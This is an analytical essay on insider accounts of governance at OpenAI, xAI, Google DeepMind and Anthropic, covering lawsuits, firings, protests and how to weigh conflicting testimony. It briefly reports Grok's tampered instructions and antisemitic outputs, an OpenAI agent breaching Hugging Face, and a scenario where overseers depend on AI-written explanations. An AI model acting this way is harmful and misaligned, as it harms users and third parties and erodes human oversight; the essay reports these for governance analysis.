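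The two men therefore disagree mainly about the motive. Achiam had a large financial stake in OpenAI, but he described an event that dozens of people saw, and his colleagues presented the trophy at the next all-hands meeting, years before there was a lawsuit. He is thus unlikely to have invented the exchange or its connection with safety. Musk's explanation also fits the occasion poorly, because he was leaving OpenAI and had no project there to put back on course. The project under discussion was his own plan at Tesla.

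One insult is weak evidence of how a person runs a company. What happened to the employee afterwards matters more, and Achiam stayed at OpenAI for eight more years and rose to a senior post. But Musk had just given up his power there, whereas he kept it at xAI.

### Accounts of xAI

The earliest evidence about xAI's culture comes from its own explanations for the failures of its chatbot, Grok. In February 2025, users found that Grok had instructions to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that the engineer, Igor Babuschkin, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. Babuschkin said that the employee had not yet absorbed xAI's culture, that Musk was not involved, and that the company had reversed the change. In May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide"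 in unrelated conversations. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation, and promised to prevent staff from doing this without review.

If one employee could twice change what millions of users read, xAI had no effective review of changes to Grok. Blaming individuals does not explain that failure, which matters more than who made the changes. In July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and attributed this to a faulty code update.

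Devin Kim, an engineer who was working on safety at the time, disputes that explanation. He joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about 30 employees, and sued it in a California court in June 2026. The complaint his lawyers filed, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), alleges that xAI had given Grok clumsy instructions to overcome a supposed bias instead of fixing the model's training. Kim says he had already warned his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, that Grok treated some racial groups worse than others.

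According to the complaint, Ba said that "AI safety is useless" and that "AI will kill us all anyway". He also allegedly misdescribed a coding model in August 2025 to avoid tests that EU law required, until Musk intervened. Kim sent a report on discrimination to the legal department that month and briefed Musk on Friday 12 September. The following Monday, days before Kim was due to present the safety project to xAI's leaders, Ba told him that it was "not working out" and dismissed him. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's outside safety adviser, joined the meeting by phone and objected. Kim wrote to Musk that night asking for his job back and got no answer.

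xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters' *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* (2026). Ba, who had left four months before Kim sued, does not seem to have replied in public. The complaint contains allegations that no court has tested.

The timing supports Kim, but he had been making similar complaints since December 2024, and xAI had kept him on and even let him move to safety work full-time. Hendrycks is the most useful potential witness, because he heard part of the meeting and argued with Ba about it later that night. Kim says Ba kept changing his reasons during that argument, which would be a sign of retaliation if Hendrycks confirmed it. But Hendrycks co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that named Kim its president the week before Kim sued.

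Kim cannot rely on SB-53's whistleblower protection, because the law took effect after Ba fired him. He has to show that he reasonably thought xAI was breaking some other law. This probably explains why his lawyers connect Grok's potential answers about bombs and anthrax to a federal ban on teaching people to make weapons.

Kim describes Musk as wanting proper safety tests and Ba as ignoring him. Two former employees who spoke anonymously to The Verge in February 2026 described nearly the opposite. Futurism's *Safety Last* quotes one as calling safety "a dead org at xAI" and reports the other as saying that Musk was trying to make the model "more unhinged" because he saw safety measures as censorship. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns and frustration* draws on the same interviews, so the many articles that followed rely on the same two sources.

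Both descriptions of Musk could be partly right. He may want tests for biological weapons while objecting to limits on what Grok can say about politics or sex. Kim's own complaint says Musk wanted the models to reject anything he perceived as "woke". Kim also had a reason to go easy on Musk, because he had asked Musk to reinstate him. And even if Ba defied Musk's instructions, Musk had the power to replace him. According to the complaint, Musk told Kim that Ba could not name any rubric xAI used to evaluate its models, yet Ba kept his job for five more months.

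Musk answered the critics by writing that "everyone's job is safety" (MEXC, *Everyone's job is safety*, 2026). He dismissed separate safety departments as a way to calm outsiders, and said that Tesla and SpaceX had none. He has a point, since a safety team without power can be mostly for show. But federal safety regulators can order Tesla to recall cars or refuse SpaceX a launch licence, and no regulator has comparable power over Grok. Musk also testified that he did not know what a "safety card" was, although xAI issues them for its models.

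### Why xAI's founders left

All eleven co-founders Musk recruited for xAI had reportedly left by 28 March 2026, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). Musk said that some of the departures were part of a reorganisation to "improve speed of execution", in which xAI "had to part with some people". In March he wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it "from the foundations up". Fortune (2026) reports that he compared this with an earlier process at Tesla.

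Musk's co-founders have said little against him. Babuschkin praised Musk when he left in August 2025 to invest in AI safety research. Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, reports that Ba, who had led both research and safety, thanked Musk when he resigned. Another co-founder, Guodong Zhang, left in March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026). Kim had discussed xAI's approach to safety with Zhang before joining, and later sent Zhang his findings on discrimination.

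They may have had no serious complaint. Founders of start-ups often leave after a sale, and some of these men had become very rich. But anyone who still held shares had reason to be polite just before SpaceX sold stock to the public. OpenAI (2025) said in court that employees were fleeing xAI, but OpenAI is a competitor and was defending itself against xAI's accusation that it had poached staff and stolen trade secrets. A judge dismissed that case in June 2026 (The Straits Times, *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*, 2026), but she ruled on the alleged theft and not on why people had left.

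### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control

DeepMind's founders tried to solve the problem of control before it caused a public dispute. When Google bought the lab in 2014, they got Google to promise an ethics board and a ban on military uses of their technology. Google never published the board's membership. Isaacson writes that the board met once, at SpaceX, and that Musk was a member.

DeepMind's founders then spent years negotiating for legal independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had proposed, among other ideas, a structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google would have had to keep paying for a lab it no longer fully controlled. The lab was losing hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and in 2019 Google's parent, Alphabet, wrote off a £1.1 billion loan to DeepMind.

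In April 2021, Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, told staff that Google had ended talks about giving the lab more autonomy. He said a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the ethics of their work. A DeepMind spokesperson told The Wall Street Journal that the partnership with Google had been extremely successful.

DeepMind's founders had little to bargain with, because they had already sold the company and it needed its parent's computers and money. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, could threaten to move to Microsoft together in 2023. Hassabis instead gained influence when Google merged DeepMind with its Google Brain research group in 2023 and put him in charge of both. He now has far more say over Google's AI than he had in 2021, but Google can take that authority away.

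### Timnit Gebru's departure

Timnit Gebru's employment at Google ended in December 2020 after a dispute over a research paper. She co-led a team that studied the ethics of AI, and had co-written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the costs and biases of large language models, which Google was using in its search engine. Managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees from it. She replied with conditions, including that Google tell her who had reviewed the paper, and said that if Google didn't meet them, she would agree on a date to leave. Google answered that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says that she had not resigned and that Google fired her.

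Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work and that the authors had submitted it a day before the deadline, when the company required two weeks for review. Google also objected to an email Gebru had sent to an internal group criticising its diversity efforts. Her colleagues replied that many papers went through review with a day's notice or less. If so, Google enforced a rule against her that it let others ignore. That would be one of the better signs of retaliation, though it would not settle whether the review was right about the paper.

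About 2,700 Google employees and more than 4,000 outsiders signed a letter supporting Gebru. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, responded by apologising that the episode had made people doubt their place at the company, and ordered a review. After the review, in February 2021, Google changed its procedures for sensitive departures but did not publish the findings. That same day it fired Margaret Mitchell, Gebru's co-lead, for moving confidential files out of the company, and neither woman returned. Mitchell had reportedly been searching her emails for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

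### Protests over military work

Google's employees had more success in 2018. Thousands signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and pledged not to build AI for weapons. The contract was small for Google, and the pledge required it to give up little at the time.

Later protests achieved much less. In April 2024 Google fired about 50 people after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. The organisers said some of those fired had only been bystanders, while Google said it had confirmed that each one took part in the disruption. The following month nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of the lab, signed the letter asking for an end to military contracts. Time magazine reported in August that the signers said leaders had given them no meaningful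 response. Google said the Nimbus contract was not aimed at classified or military work and that customers had to follow its terms.

In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge on weapons. Hassabis, who had once obtained a ban on military use, publicly defended the change. He and another executive, James Manyika, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together on national security. Hassabis may have changed his mind as the world changed, or he may have had little choice. Outsiders cannot tell, because the head of a subsidiary rarely criticises its parent in public.

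In April 2026 more than 600 Google employees, many of them at DeepMind, asked Pichai to refuse classified military work. The Information reported almost immediately that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. Google said it still opposed domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The next month DeepMind staff in Britain sought recognition for two trade unions. Recognition would give staff a standing body to represent them, so they would not have to rely on petitions, but British law would oblige their employer to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, not over its choice of customers.

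The public learned from the protests which promises Google's staff thought the company was breaking. The protests changed a decision only once, when Google had little to lose by agreeing.

### How much outsiders can see

The four labs differ at least as much in how much evidence has reached the public as in what that evidence shows.

| Lab | Sworn accounts of its leaders | Other insider accounts | What remains hidden |
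| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Extensive: directors, executives and staff | Many named critics and defenders, plus leaked memos | The full findings on Altman's conduct; records of the 2026 dismissals |
| Anthropic | Little about its internal culture | Named staff who speak openly about risk; one leaked memo; anonymous critics | How the founders settle disagreements |
| Google DeepMind | Little about its relations with Google | Petitions, mostly from people who are not senior; press reports | What its leaders have asked Google for, and what Google refused |
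| xAI | Little, though Musk testified at length about OpenAI | One lawsuit, a few anonymous interviews, polite farewells | Why the founders left; who approves a release |

The trial over Musk's lawsuit revealed much about OpenAI but little about his own lab, xAI. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), he avoided elaborating on xAI because SpaceX was in the quiet period that US regulators impose before a share sale. The share sale may not reveal much either. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* describes a complaint by SOC Investment Group, an adviser to union-affiliated pension funds, that staff turnover at xAI should have prompted SpaceX to analyse whether the lab's assets had lost value. The group owns no SpaceX stock and had criticised the company before, but investors would reasonably want to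 know why every co-founder had left.

The number of disputes outsiders hear about depends on how many happen and how likely each is to become public. Suppose two labs each have ten serious disputes a year. The first has independent directors who demand explanations and a rival who sues, and half of its disputes become public. The second has neither, and one in ten becomes public. Newspapers will report five disputes at the first lab and one at the second, so the second will look much calmer although it is no better run.

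An independent board leads to more disputes and a fuller record of them. A founder who cannot be removed will never face a crisis like Altman's firing, however little he tells his board. At a lab owned by a parent company, a disagreement can stay hidden for years. DeepMind's leaders negotiated with Google for years over who should control the technology, the same issue that split OpenAI, and the public learned of the negotiations only after DeepMind's leaders had lost.

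A lab whose staff say little in public may be hiding problems, or it may simply be well run. Outsiders can look for evidence that its leaders cannot easily conceal, such as how long senior people stay. xAI lost all eleven of its recruited founders in less than three years, while all seven of Anthropic's founders are still there after nearly six.

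## How to weigh conflicting insider accounts

Insider accounts conflict even at OpenAI, where outsiders have the most to read. Mira Murati swore that Sam Altman had sometimes deceived her, while Altman swore that he was honest. Three researchers wrote that they had done their jobs, and OpenAI replied that they had broken its rules. Readers can't question any of these people, but they can work out what each was in a position to know and whether those who agree are independent sources.

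### What each kind of account can show

The table runs roughly from the most reliable kind of account to the least.

| Kind of account | Good evidence for | Poor evidence for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Document made at the time | What its author knew, believed or did on that date | Whether the author's beliefs were true |
| Sworn testimony | What the witness personally saw, said and did | Other people's motives |
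| Named essay or letter | The author's own experience and reasons | How many colleagues would agree |
| Anonymous source | The existence of a complaint, and where to look next | How common the complaint is |
| Company statement | The company's official position, promises and concessions | Why the company acted |

A document written at the time deserves the most weight because its author could not adjust it to fit later events, but it can still be wrong. Ilya Sutskever's 2023 memo is excellent evidence that he, then OpenAI's chief scientist, believed Altman was a liar. It is much weaker evidence that Altman was one, because Sutskever took most of the material from Murati. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he says he was "pretty careful" and wanted to build a picture from many small pieces of evidence. He was also arguing for Altman's dismissal, and a document written to persuade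 needs more caution than routine minutes do.

Testimony comes next because lying under oath is a crime and the other side's lawyers can ask questions, though witnesses can still misremember. Such questions revealed how few people Sutskever had spoken to before he sent the memo.

The deposition can also be used to check one press account. OpenAI's lawyer read Sutskever two sentences from a March 2025 Wall Street Journal article, for which Sutskever had not spoken to the reporter. He confirmed that he had waited for a board that might agree to replace Altman, but denied that he had expected employees to cheer the firing. If he remembers correctly, the Journal was right about his timing and wrong about his expectations. People often describe a colleague's actions more accurately than his thoughts, because they have to guess what he is thinking.

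Someone who publishes an essay under their own name risks their reputation and usually has room for more detail than a witness does, but they are still a better source on themselves than on others. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo could explain why he had left OpenAI, but he told Fortune that he could not speak for everyone else who had left. He suspected that they shared his belief that the company was fairly close to building AGI and was not ready for it. That suspicion deserves less weight than his account of his own reasons. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

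Anonymous sources sometimes report what nobody would dare to say on the record, but readers have to trust the reporter's judgement of who the sources are and what they want.

A company statement is most useful where someone can later check it. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside safety assessors. Outsiders can find out whether it signed those contracts, but they can't check the same statement's claim that OpenAI has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

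This ranking can reverse in particular cases. For example, an anonymous engineer who watched a safety test fail knows more about the failure than a director who swears that somebody told her about it.

### What distorts an account

Rivalry is the most obvious source of distortion, since many of the best-informed critics of a lab now work for its competitors. According to Semafor, the memos that *The New Yorker* obtained included some by Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who both went on to found AI companies. Both men compiled their memos while they worked at OpenAI, so commercial competition can't explain what they wrote, but rivalry inside the company might. Sutskever accused Altman of "pitting Jakub [Pachocki] against Ilya", so he was complaining partly on his own behalf.

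According to Bloomberg, OpenAI argued that Elon Musk sued mainly to undermine a top competitor of xAI. If that is right, Musk's motive is a better reason to doubt his own evidence than to doubt Murati's testimony, since it does not make her testimony any less accurate.

Money can influence people who defend a lab as well as people who attack it. Joshua Achiam held more than $10 million of OpenAI equity when he testified in the company's support. Sutskever told Musk's lawyer that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI, that it had grown since he left, and that the company was probably paying his legal fees, though nobody there had told him which lawyers to hire. These interests gave him a reason to avoid damaging the company. He nevertheless confirmed to the jury in 2026 that he had accused Altman of lying, according to Fortune (2026). His evidence against Altman is therefore slightly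 more credible than it would otherwise be, and his evidence in Altman's favor slightly less. His own AI company complicates this, because it gives him a reason to want OpenAI weaker.

It is hard to know how much to discount an insider's account because of a grievance. Someone who has lost a job or an argument has a motive to exaggerate, but people who were treated badly are also the main witnesses to bad treatment. A reader who ignored everyone with a grievance would hear mostly from people the leader had treated well.

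Even honest witnesses tend to remember having expected an outcome once they know it. A warning given before an accident therefore usually deserves more credit than a later recollection that everyone was worried. Sutskever's deposition is unusual because he admitted that he had known less about the GPT-4 Turbo review than he thought at the time.

Legal advice mostly leads insiders to say nothing. Sutskever's lawyer would not let him give a figure for his stake in OpenAI, although Musk's lawyer argued that the amount was relevant to bias. A careful lawyer gives the same advice whether or not the client has something to hide, so a refusal to answer is weak evidence either way.

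Confidentiality also limits who can speak and how much they can say. When staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their 2024 letter on the right to warn, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that they offered few details. Confidentiality agreements may have kept them from sharing alarming details, or they may have had little beyond a general worry, and the letter would look equally vague to an outsider either way.

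People who are free to talk may also be unrepresentative. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees and 100 of them distrust the chief executive. Half of them agree to speak to a reporter, along with one in twenty of the other 900. She interviews 50 people who distrust him and 45 who do not, so most of her sources distrust him even though nine in ten employees do not.

This kind of caution applies to Ronan Farrow's finding that most of his sources could not rely on what Altman told them. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* quotes him describing the investigation, which took a year and a half and yielded over 200 pages of documents. It is good evidence that many people felt misled, but it can't show what share of Altman's colleagues did. Still, accounts from a chief executive's closest colleagues matter more here than accounts from a random sample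 of staff would.

### Accounts that share a source

Several witnesses are better than one only if each learned what they know independently. A simple calculation, using illustrative numbers that do not describe any real charge, shows how much this matters.

Suppose that a charge against a chief executive starts at odds of 1 to 3, meaning that it has one chance of being true for every three of being false, or a probability of 25%. Then somebody makes an accusation of a kind that is three times likelier if the charge is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability, is to multiply the odds by that ratio:

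new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the charge is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

One accusation raises the odds from 1 to 3 to even. Further accusations multiply them again, but only if they are independent.

| Accusations | Calculation | Odds that the charge is true | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1/3 | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| One | 1/3 × 3 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
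| Four, all independent | 1/3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 | 27 to 1 | 96% |
| Four, but three repeat one source | 1/3 × 3 × 3 | 3 to 1 | 75% |

In the last row, three of the four accusers heard the story from the same colleague, and the fourth has independent knowledge. The three would repeat what they heard whether or not it was true, so together they count as one accusation. This makes the chance that the chief executive is innocent 25% rather than 4%, although the number of accusers is the same.

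Real cases usually fall between these extremes. Someone who repeats a story adds some evidence if they checked it first, but almost none if they trusted the teller. A useful test is whether a witness would still make the accusation if the first source had never spoken.

Much of Sutskever's memo fails this test. Murati was his source for the claim that Altman had set her against Daniela Amodei, and for a damaging rumour about how Greg Brockman had left an earlier employer. Sutskever did not check the rumour with Brockman. He also did not speak to Diane Yoon, a colleague who had attended some of the meetings between Altman and Murati that he described and could have given the directors an independent account.

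Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports that Musk's lawyers challenged Altman in court with testimony from the same sources: Murati, Sutskever and Helen Toner. Murati had supplied much of Sutskever's material, and Toner traced the firing to a conversation with Sutskever, so their accounts of the same events amount to fewer than three independent sources. Toner's complaints about what Altman told the board are more independent because, as a director, she received that information herself.

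News coverage can also make one source look like several. Semafor and IBTimes UK both summarised the *New Yorker* investigation, and the podcast episode *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026) discussed it, so all three trace back to the same reporting. Reports of the October 2026 dismissals rely mostly on the researchers' letter and posts and on OpenAI's replies. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) was still restating the two sides' positions two weeks later.

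### Denials and admissions

Altman told the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." Honest and dishonest chief executives would both say this, so the likelihood ratio is about 1, and the statement should not count for or against him.

A specific denial can be worth more than a vague one, because the speaker risks being exposed if it is false. Jasmine Wang, for example, said she asked to lose her access to an executive's email and reported a message she had opened by accident. Both actions should have left records at OpenAI, so the company could prove it if she had invented them.

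An admission against the speaker's interest can greatly raise the odds that a charge is true. To continue the illustration, suppose that one in ten guilty executives would admit to a charge, but only one in 200 innocent ones would. An admission is then 20 times as likely if the charge is true, so odds of 1 to 3 become nearly 7 to 1. Two independent accusers would raise them only to 3 to 1.

It is not always clear whether an admission is against interest. When Sutskever admitted that he had no first-hand knowledge about GPT-4 Turbo, he damaged his reputation for care but helped a company in which he held a stake. Wang's admission that she opened a sensitive email did her little harm, since OpenAI already knew. The best example of an admission against interest is the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, when Altman was back in charge. In it, the company accepted that the directors who fired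 him had accurately described their reasons, a concession it had little to gain by inventing.

### Two charges compared

The table applies this sorting to two charges.

| | Altman knowingly misled his board in 2023 | OpenAI dismissed three researchers in 2026 for raising safety concerns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither side seems to dispute | The directors had lost trust in him; Sutskever relied heavily on Murati | Tomek Korbak's job included contact with METR; Wang had access to an executive's email |
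| The two sides dispute | Whether he lied or people misunderstood him; what he told other directors about Toner | What else the researchers did; whether it broke the rules; why the company acted |
| A document could settle | What he wrote to directors about Toner and about safety processes; the lawyers' advice on GPT-4 Turbo | The investigation's findings; the policies in force and their dates; messages between the people who decided |

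The strength of the charge against Altman depends on how it is stated. Several people say from their own experience that he told colleagues inconsistent things. Murati says he did this to her, and Sutskever says Altman did it to him and Pachocki. These are different episodes with different witnesses, so the shared material in the memo matters less. Amodei's memos appear to be a further source, though he had reportedly wanted Brockman fired. Altman probably did give people conflicting impressions, and he has admitted to being a people pleaser.

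The narrower charge, that Altman knowingly gave the board false information, has fewer independent witnesses. Toner and Tasha McCauley both made it under oath, but they had discussed Altman at length before they fired him, so their accounts should count for less than two independent ones. Adam D'Angelo's view would carry unusual weight because he voted to remove Altman and then stayed on the board that brought him back, so he has reasons to defend both decisions.

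The lack of a decisive document helps Altman slightly. After two weeks of testimony, Bloomberg Law had not seen a "smoking-gun document". Musk's lawyers wanted to discredit Altman and could demand records from OpenAI, so they might have found one if it existed. But they were mainly trying to prove what Altman had promised Musk, and people often mislead each other in conversation, which may leave no written record. On balance, the narrower charge is perhaps more likely than not, but well short of certain.

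There is less evidence about the 2026 dismissals. OpenAI would deny retaliation whether or not it had retaliated, and the researchers might sincerely believe they were victims of it even if the company had fired them for an ordinary breach of its rules. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports Mikita Balesni's belief that the company fired them "for prioritizing safety" over its near-term corporate interests. Balesni witnessed his exit call but not the decision to fire him, so his belief is an inference about other people's motives.

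The three researchers differ from the accusers in the worked example because each described a different conversation with the company, and none could confirm what happened in the others'. They also wrote their letter together, so they could have made their accounts fit. Their descriptions of what OpenAI told them are useful, but their theory about its motive is only slightly more credible because three people share it rather than one.

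OpenAI's public explanation has at least been consistent. According to Forlini, the company said on 1 October that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", and it gave essentially the same reason a week later. Employers that invent a pretext often change their story, but an explanation this vague is easy to repeat.

This evidence doesn't change the odds of retaliation much either way, so a reader's conclusion will depend mostly on how likely retaliation seemed at the start. Someone who remembers the exit contracts of 2024 may begin by thinking it likely, while someone who notices how many OpenAI employees have criticised the industry and kept their jobs may begin by thinking it unlikely. Both views should be tentative, since one dated policy or one message between executives could overturn either.

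### Disputes about facts and norms

Some disagreements would remain even with a complete set of documents. In a dispute about facts, the two sides describe different events, as Sutskever and Toner do about OpenAI's brief talks with Anthropic in November 2023. Dario or Daniela Amodei could help settle who proposed what.

In a dispute about norms, both sides accept the events but disagree about whether anyone did wrong. Altman does not seem to have denied that the directors had no notice of ChatGPT's launch, so the remaining disagreement is whether he owed them any. Likewise, nobody disputes that Toner co-wrote the paper that Sutskever disliked, but others might think an AI policy researcher should keep publishing after joining a board. More testimony would not resolve either disagreement. The two sides would need to argue about what a company and its directors owe each other.

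Sometimes people disagree mainly about a word. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team. Both sides could agree on where every member now works and still disagree about whether to call the team "disbanded". It would be more useful to know how many people still assess catastrophic risks, whom they report to, and whether they can delay a release.

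The dispute over the 2026 dismissals is about both facts and norms. In a statement quoted by CBS News, OpenAI said the researchers had broken "clear policies". Korbak and colleagues wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time". These claims could both be true if the company had a clear written rule that hardly anybody followed. In the terms used earlier, OpenAI would then be appealing to a stated norm and the researchers to a practised one.

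Records could show whether the rule was new or widely ignored, but not whether a warning would have been enough. An executive who had just discovered a leak might argue that some secrets are too dangerous to give anyone who leaks them a second chance. Whether that argument holds here would depend on what the researchers had shared.

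## Whether insider accounts justify distrust of self-governance

Legislators, and perhaps some readers, have to decide how far to trust AI labs to control their own risks, even if they are unsure whether Altman misled his board or why OpenAI dismissed three researchers. Legislators may never see most of the records that could settle those disputes.

### Trust and trustworthiness

A lab is *trustworthy* if it can control its risks and keeps its commitments when they become burdensome. People *trust* a lab if they rely on it without checking. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that people should aim to place their trust well rather than to trust more. An honest stranger who offers to look after someone's savings deserves trust, but the saver cannot know that and would be foolish to accept.

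*Distrust* means expecting someone to fail or deceive others, and it requires evidence against them, while withholding trust requires only a lack of evidence in their favour. A person can therefore refuse a stranger's offer without accusing him of anything. People can reasonably demand more evidence before trusting someone when they have more to lose.

Trust in a person differs from trust in an institution. An honest chief executive is not enough to make a company trustworthy, because he may retire or his subordinates may hide problems from him. A company can also be trustworthy under a deceptive chief executive if its directors reliably catch him. Much of the evidence about OpenAI concerns Altman's character. That evidence bears on self-governance only to the extent that it also shows how well the company's other checks worked.

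### The argument and its opening premise

People who want outside checks on AI labs often reason from insider accounts, roughly as follows:

1. Self-governance protects the public only if the people who oversee a lab's leaders are truthfully informed and able to act.
2. In governance crises, insiders have reported that these overseers were neither.
3. The incentives behind those failures persist.
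4. Outsiders cannot check for themselves whether a lab is governing itself well.
5. Outsiders therefore have no good reason to trust self-governance unless somebody outside the lab also checks it.

Someone can accept this conclusion and still believe that every lab is well run, because the conclusion is about what outsiders have reason to rely on. It also leaves open who should check the labs.

The opening premise is nearly true by definition, since people who hear false reports, or cannot act on true ones, are not overseeing anything. If anything, its conditions are too weak, because well-informed and powerful directors might still choose profit.

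Good information may also become harder to get. Daniel Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee that he resigned from OpenAI partly because he lost confidence that it would behave responsibly and partly to speak more freely. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he described a future in which AI systems do most AI research and people resemble "the board of directors to a company composed entirely of AIs", dependent on explanations the AIs write. If he is right, a lab's executives could end up as poorly informed as OpenAI's directors said they were in 2023.

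### Toner and McCauley against Taylor and Summers

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley published the best-known version of the argument in *The Economist* in May 2024, six months after they left OpenAI's board. They wrote that they had joined cautiously hopeful that the company's structure could be a model for others, but had since concluded that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". In their view, Altman's behaviour had undermined the board's oversight of important decisions and internal safety procedures. They called on governments to regulate the industry, but warned that large companies might capture the regulators or use the rules to keep out competitors.

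Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, who had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back, replied in the same magazine a few days later. They rejected the two women's account, pointing out that both women had contributed to WilmerHale's review and that the firm had found that product safety concerns had not prompted the firing. They added that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact.

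The two sides were partly arguing about different things. WilmerHale's finding explains why the directors acted. Toner and McCauley complained that the board could not oversee the company properly, which could be true even if no particular product had alarmed them. Taylor and Summers were also vouching for Altman, while Toner and McCauley were describing a company whose directors depended on his candour. If Altman told the new board everything in early 2024, OpenAI was better run than before, but its directors still relied on him to keep doing so.

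Taylor and Summers were insiders too, and their account deserves weight. However, a director's specific report that she learned of a product launch on Twitter is stronger evidence than a general report of being satisfied, because directors can feel well informed without knowing what they have not been told. The new directors were also dealing with Altman just after he had briefly lost his job for a lack of candour, when he had strong reason to be forthcoming.

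OpenAI's failure to govern itself does not show that every other governance design would fail. Toner and McCauley argued that if any company could have governed itself, it would have been OpenAI, which had a charitable mission and a board that investors could not outvote. But by November 2023 that board was small and inexperienced, and half its members were company executives. A larger and more experienced board might have done better.

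The claim that overseers were uninformed and unable to act is well supported for OpenAI in 2023. Its directors had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive but could not make the dismissal last. There is much less evidence from other labs. At xAI, nobody inside the lab can overrule Musk, and Google DeepMind's first ethics board reportedly met once. No director or trustee of Anthropic seems to have complained publicly of being misled, which could mean that the company keeps them well informed or that they have not yet had reason to check.

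### Whether the incentives persist

OpenAI and Anthropic have more money at stake than OpenAI had in 2023, and their employees own shares that could lose value in a long delay. Anthropic has also sold shares to the public, which brought it under laws against misleading investors. Those laws may make it more candid, but mainly about what affects its share price.

The best evidence that the pressure persists is that the labs' leaders keep asking for outside rules. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that it should consider licensing powerful models. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for companies to "pace the frontier". Pip White, who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, wrote in a December letter that Amodei had since proposed five principles for AI safety legislation. As White (2026) explains in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, one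 of them is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build more capable AI. Amodei would have little reason to ask for a speed limit if he thought that each lab's own restraint was enough, though these leaders could be asking for rules that suit their own companies.

Lawsuits create an incentive in the other direction. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that an advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face incident. The group is seeking a court order to keep the company's agents out of other people's computers, not damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the breach was serious. Josh Hawley, the Republican senator who chaired the hearing, suggested that developers should pay for any damage their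 systems cause. Such a rule would make carelessness more expensive, but courts and legislators would have to impose it.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic is the best test so far of whether outsiders can check a lab. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at the company to estimate how much AI was speeding up its research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and staff use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models free of charge.

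METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR. It мainly used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. On this index, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

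Outsiders could not have established from public information that AI progress was accelerating. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump. The acceleration became clear when METR added internal models.

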